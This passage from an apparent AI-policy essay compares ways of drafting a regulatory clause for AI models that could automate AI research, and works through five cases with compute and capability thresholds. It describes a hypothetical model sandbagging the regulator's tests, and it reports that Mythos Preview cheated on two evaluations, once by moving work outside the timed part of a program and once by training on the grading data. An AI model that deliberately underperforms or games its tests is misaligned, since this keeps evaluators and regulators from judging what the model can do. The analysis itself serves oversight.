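Paragraph 1 states the standard and gives a few examples so that nobody can read "research" as only writing code. Paragraph 2 contains the presumption, and paragraph 3 contains the safe harbor. The clause uses best estimates rather than either end of the uncertainty interval because a wrong estimate under paragraph 2 only shifts the burden of proof and does not decide the case.

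### The clauses applied to five cases

The first case uses the published figures for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The others are hypothetical:

- An efficient model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, can do everything its developer's research staff did in 2024, at twice the cost.
- An internal model has the same abilities and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but its developer never releases it.
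- A suspected sandbagger completes 30% of the regulator's long tasks but 70% of the day-long tasks that staff give it. The developer's index score has risen at 1.4 times the baseline rate.
- A developer doubles its rate of progress by increasing its training compute 27-fold in a year instead of the usual 3-fold. AI still does little of its research, and its new model completes 35% of the long tasks.

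| Case | Standard only | Number only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Probably not covered, but disputable | Covered if training took over 10^26 operations | Presumed covered, probably rebutted |
| Efficient model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Internal model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Suspected sandbagger | Unclear | Not covered | Presumed covered |
| Faster progress from compute alone | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

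#### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's index score rose at 2.66 times the baseline rate between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which meets the number-only clause's test for speed. Outsiders think Mythos Preview may well have passed the compute threshold too.

Under the mixed clause, the same figure makes statement (b) true. Statement (a) is probably also true. Anthropic reports in its system card that the model passed a mark equivalent to 40 hours of expert work on two of the three tasks that had such a mark. Three tasks are very few, so a regulator would want more of them.

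Anthropic would then have to rebut the presumption, and it has some useful evidence. Of 18 staff it surveyed, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, although four more saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind its recent gains and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them. It estimates that the model's boost to staff productivity would have to be about ten times larger for progress to double.

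In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas. The testers gave it little time, so the result may understate its ability.

The rebuttal would probably succeed, because paragraph 1 requires a model to replace a whole research staff or double the rate of progress. Anthropic admits that the interviews are its most direct evidence but also the evidence it is least able to support in public. The regulator's evaluator could examine the interviews in confidence.

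The standard-only clause gives the regulator no starting point. Anthropic based its own finding mainly on an official's qualitative judgment that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Another careful person could read "greatly speed up" more loosely and disagree.

Results from later models weakly support Anthropic's conclusion. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the earlier trend, versus 5.8 for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was a weaker model, so the finding is little evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 was on the expected trendline and well below its human engineers at AI research.

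The result also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If Anthropic's progress sped up by the same proportion then, an earlier baseline would raise the ratio for Mythos Preview from 2.66 to about 5 (2.66 × 1.9). Both clauses with numbers therefore specify the baseline months.

#### Efficient and internal models

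The number-only clause misses the efficient model, however capable, because the model's training compute is below 10^26 operations. Neither of the other two clauses depends on training compute. The mixed clause covers the model even if the model meets only one of the statements in paragraph 2, but in that case the regulator has to prove the capability.

The number-only clause does not cover the internal model, because the model has no release date from which to calculate a rate. The mixed clause applies from the first real use. Before a new model starts work, the presumption can arise only through (a) and (b), because statement (c) requires records of ordinary work.

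EU law is less clear about this case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it doesn't help the strongest models. But the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), which appears as a note to the online text of the EU AI Act's *Article 52*, leaves out models that companies use for research or development before placing them on the market. A company that used such a model only for research could therefore argue that the model was not yet a general-purpose one.

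#### Suspected sandbagging

The model suspected of sandbagging scores too low on the index to fall under the number-only clause. Under the standard-only clause, a regulator could point to the model's success in ordinary work, and the developer could answer that staff choose easier tasks than the testers do. The outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof, which the clause doesn't specify.

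Under the mixed clause, the gap between 30% and 70% is arguably credible evidence that the model held back. Statement (a) then counts as true, (c) is true anyway, and the developer has to explain the gap. If the staff's tasks were easier, the developer should be able to show that from its records.

Test scores can also be too high. Mythos Preview cheated in two of Anthropic's tests. In one, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the other, it found the data used for grading and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts. A developer could use evidence of such cheating to rebut a presumption.

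#### Faster progress from compute alone

The number-only clause covers the developer that bought more computers, even though its model does little research. The mixed clause creates no presumption, because only statement (b) is true. If the model had also passed (a), the developer could have used its compute records to show that AI had not caused the doubling. It would still have had to show that the model couldn't replace the research staff, because that ability alone is enough for a model to qualify.

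The mixed clause does well in the table partly because it was written with these cases in mind. It would do worse if a laboratory divided its research among ten specialized models that might replace the staff together, although none could alone. Adding "or group of models" to paragraph 1 would help, but someone would have to decide which models belong to the group. The clause also lacks a baseline for a developer that had no models in 2024.

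### Objections to the mixed clause

The mixed clause is more than ten times as long as the standard, and lawyers could dispute every added phrase. "Credible evidence", "ordinary work" and "well-resourced user" all need interpretation. But the standard alone would leave courts to decide what counts as a reasonable cost and whether tests without tools are good enough. The mixed clause settles some of those questions in advance, and few companies would have to read it. Worked examples, like those in the tax rule, would make it easier to apply.

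Developers could also fight over every rebuttal. ByteDance became a gatekeeper in September 2023 and sued that November. The first court ruled in eight months, using an expedited procedure (Pingen 2024, *DMA*). If AI task horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fivefold in eight months, so a ruling that took as long would concern an old model. Delay matters less under this clause because the duties apply until the regulator decides, so a developer gains little by prolonging the case. But a developer with a harmless model may carry those duties for months. That is tolerable for duties to prepare safeguards and admit evaluators, but a requirement to halt development would need a higher standard of proof or a very quick decision.

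The presumption could soon apply to every leading developer. The best models of November 2026 could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so several may meet statement (a). METR's estimate for Anthropic's rate of progress, 1.9 times the earlier rate, is close to the threshold in (b), though METR used a longer baseline. If nearly every new model triggers the presumption, the regulator will have to hear a rebuttal for each one. The regulator could raise the thresholds at the first review, but developers would press for that whether or not their models were safe. The safe harbor reduces the number of full rebuttals, since a weaker model can rely on an earlier decision about a stronger one.

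The most serious objection is that developers would treat the numbers as the real rule. A company might keep a model at 49% on the long tasks and assume that the regulator will not look further. The regulator can still find that such a model meets paragraph 1, just as the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations. But an agency with few experts will prefer cases that rest mostly on the presumption, and companies will notice if it never brings any others.

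A disclosure duty like the one in the tax rule would help. Developers would report all three measures for every strong model, including those below the line, and the regulator would examine a few of those models at random each year. A developer whose model came in at 49% would then know that the regulator might still send an evaluator to its offices.
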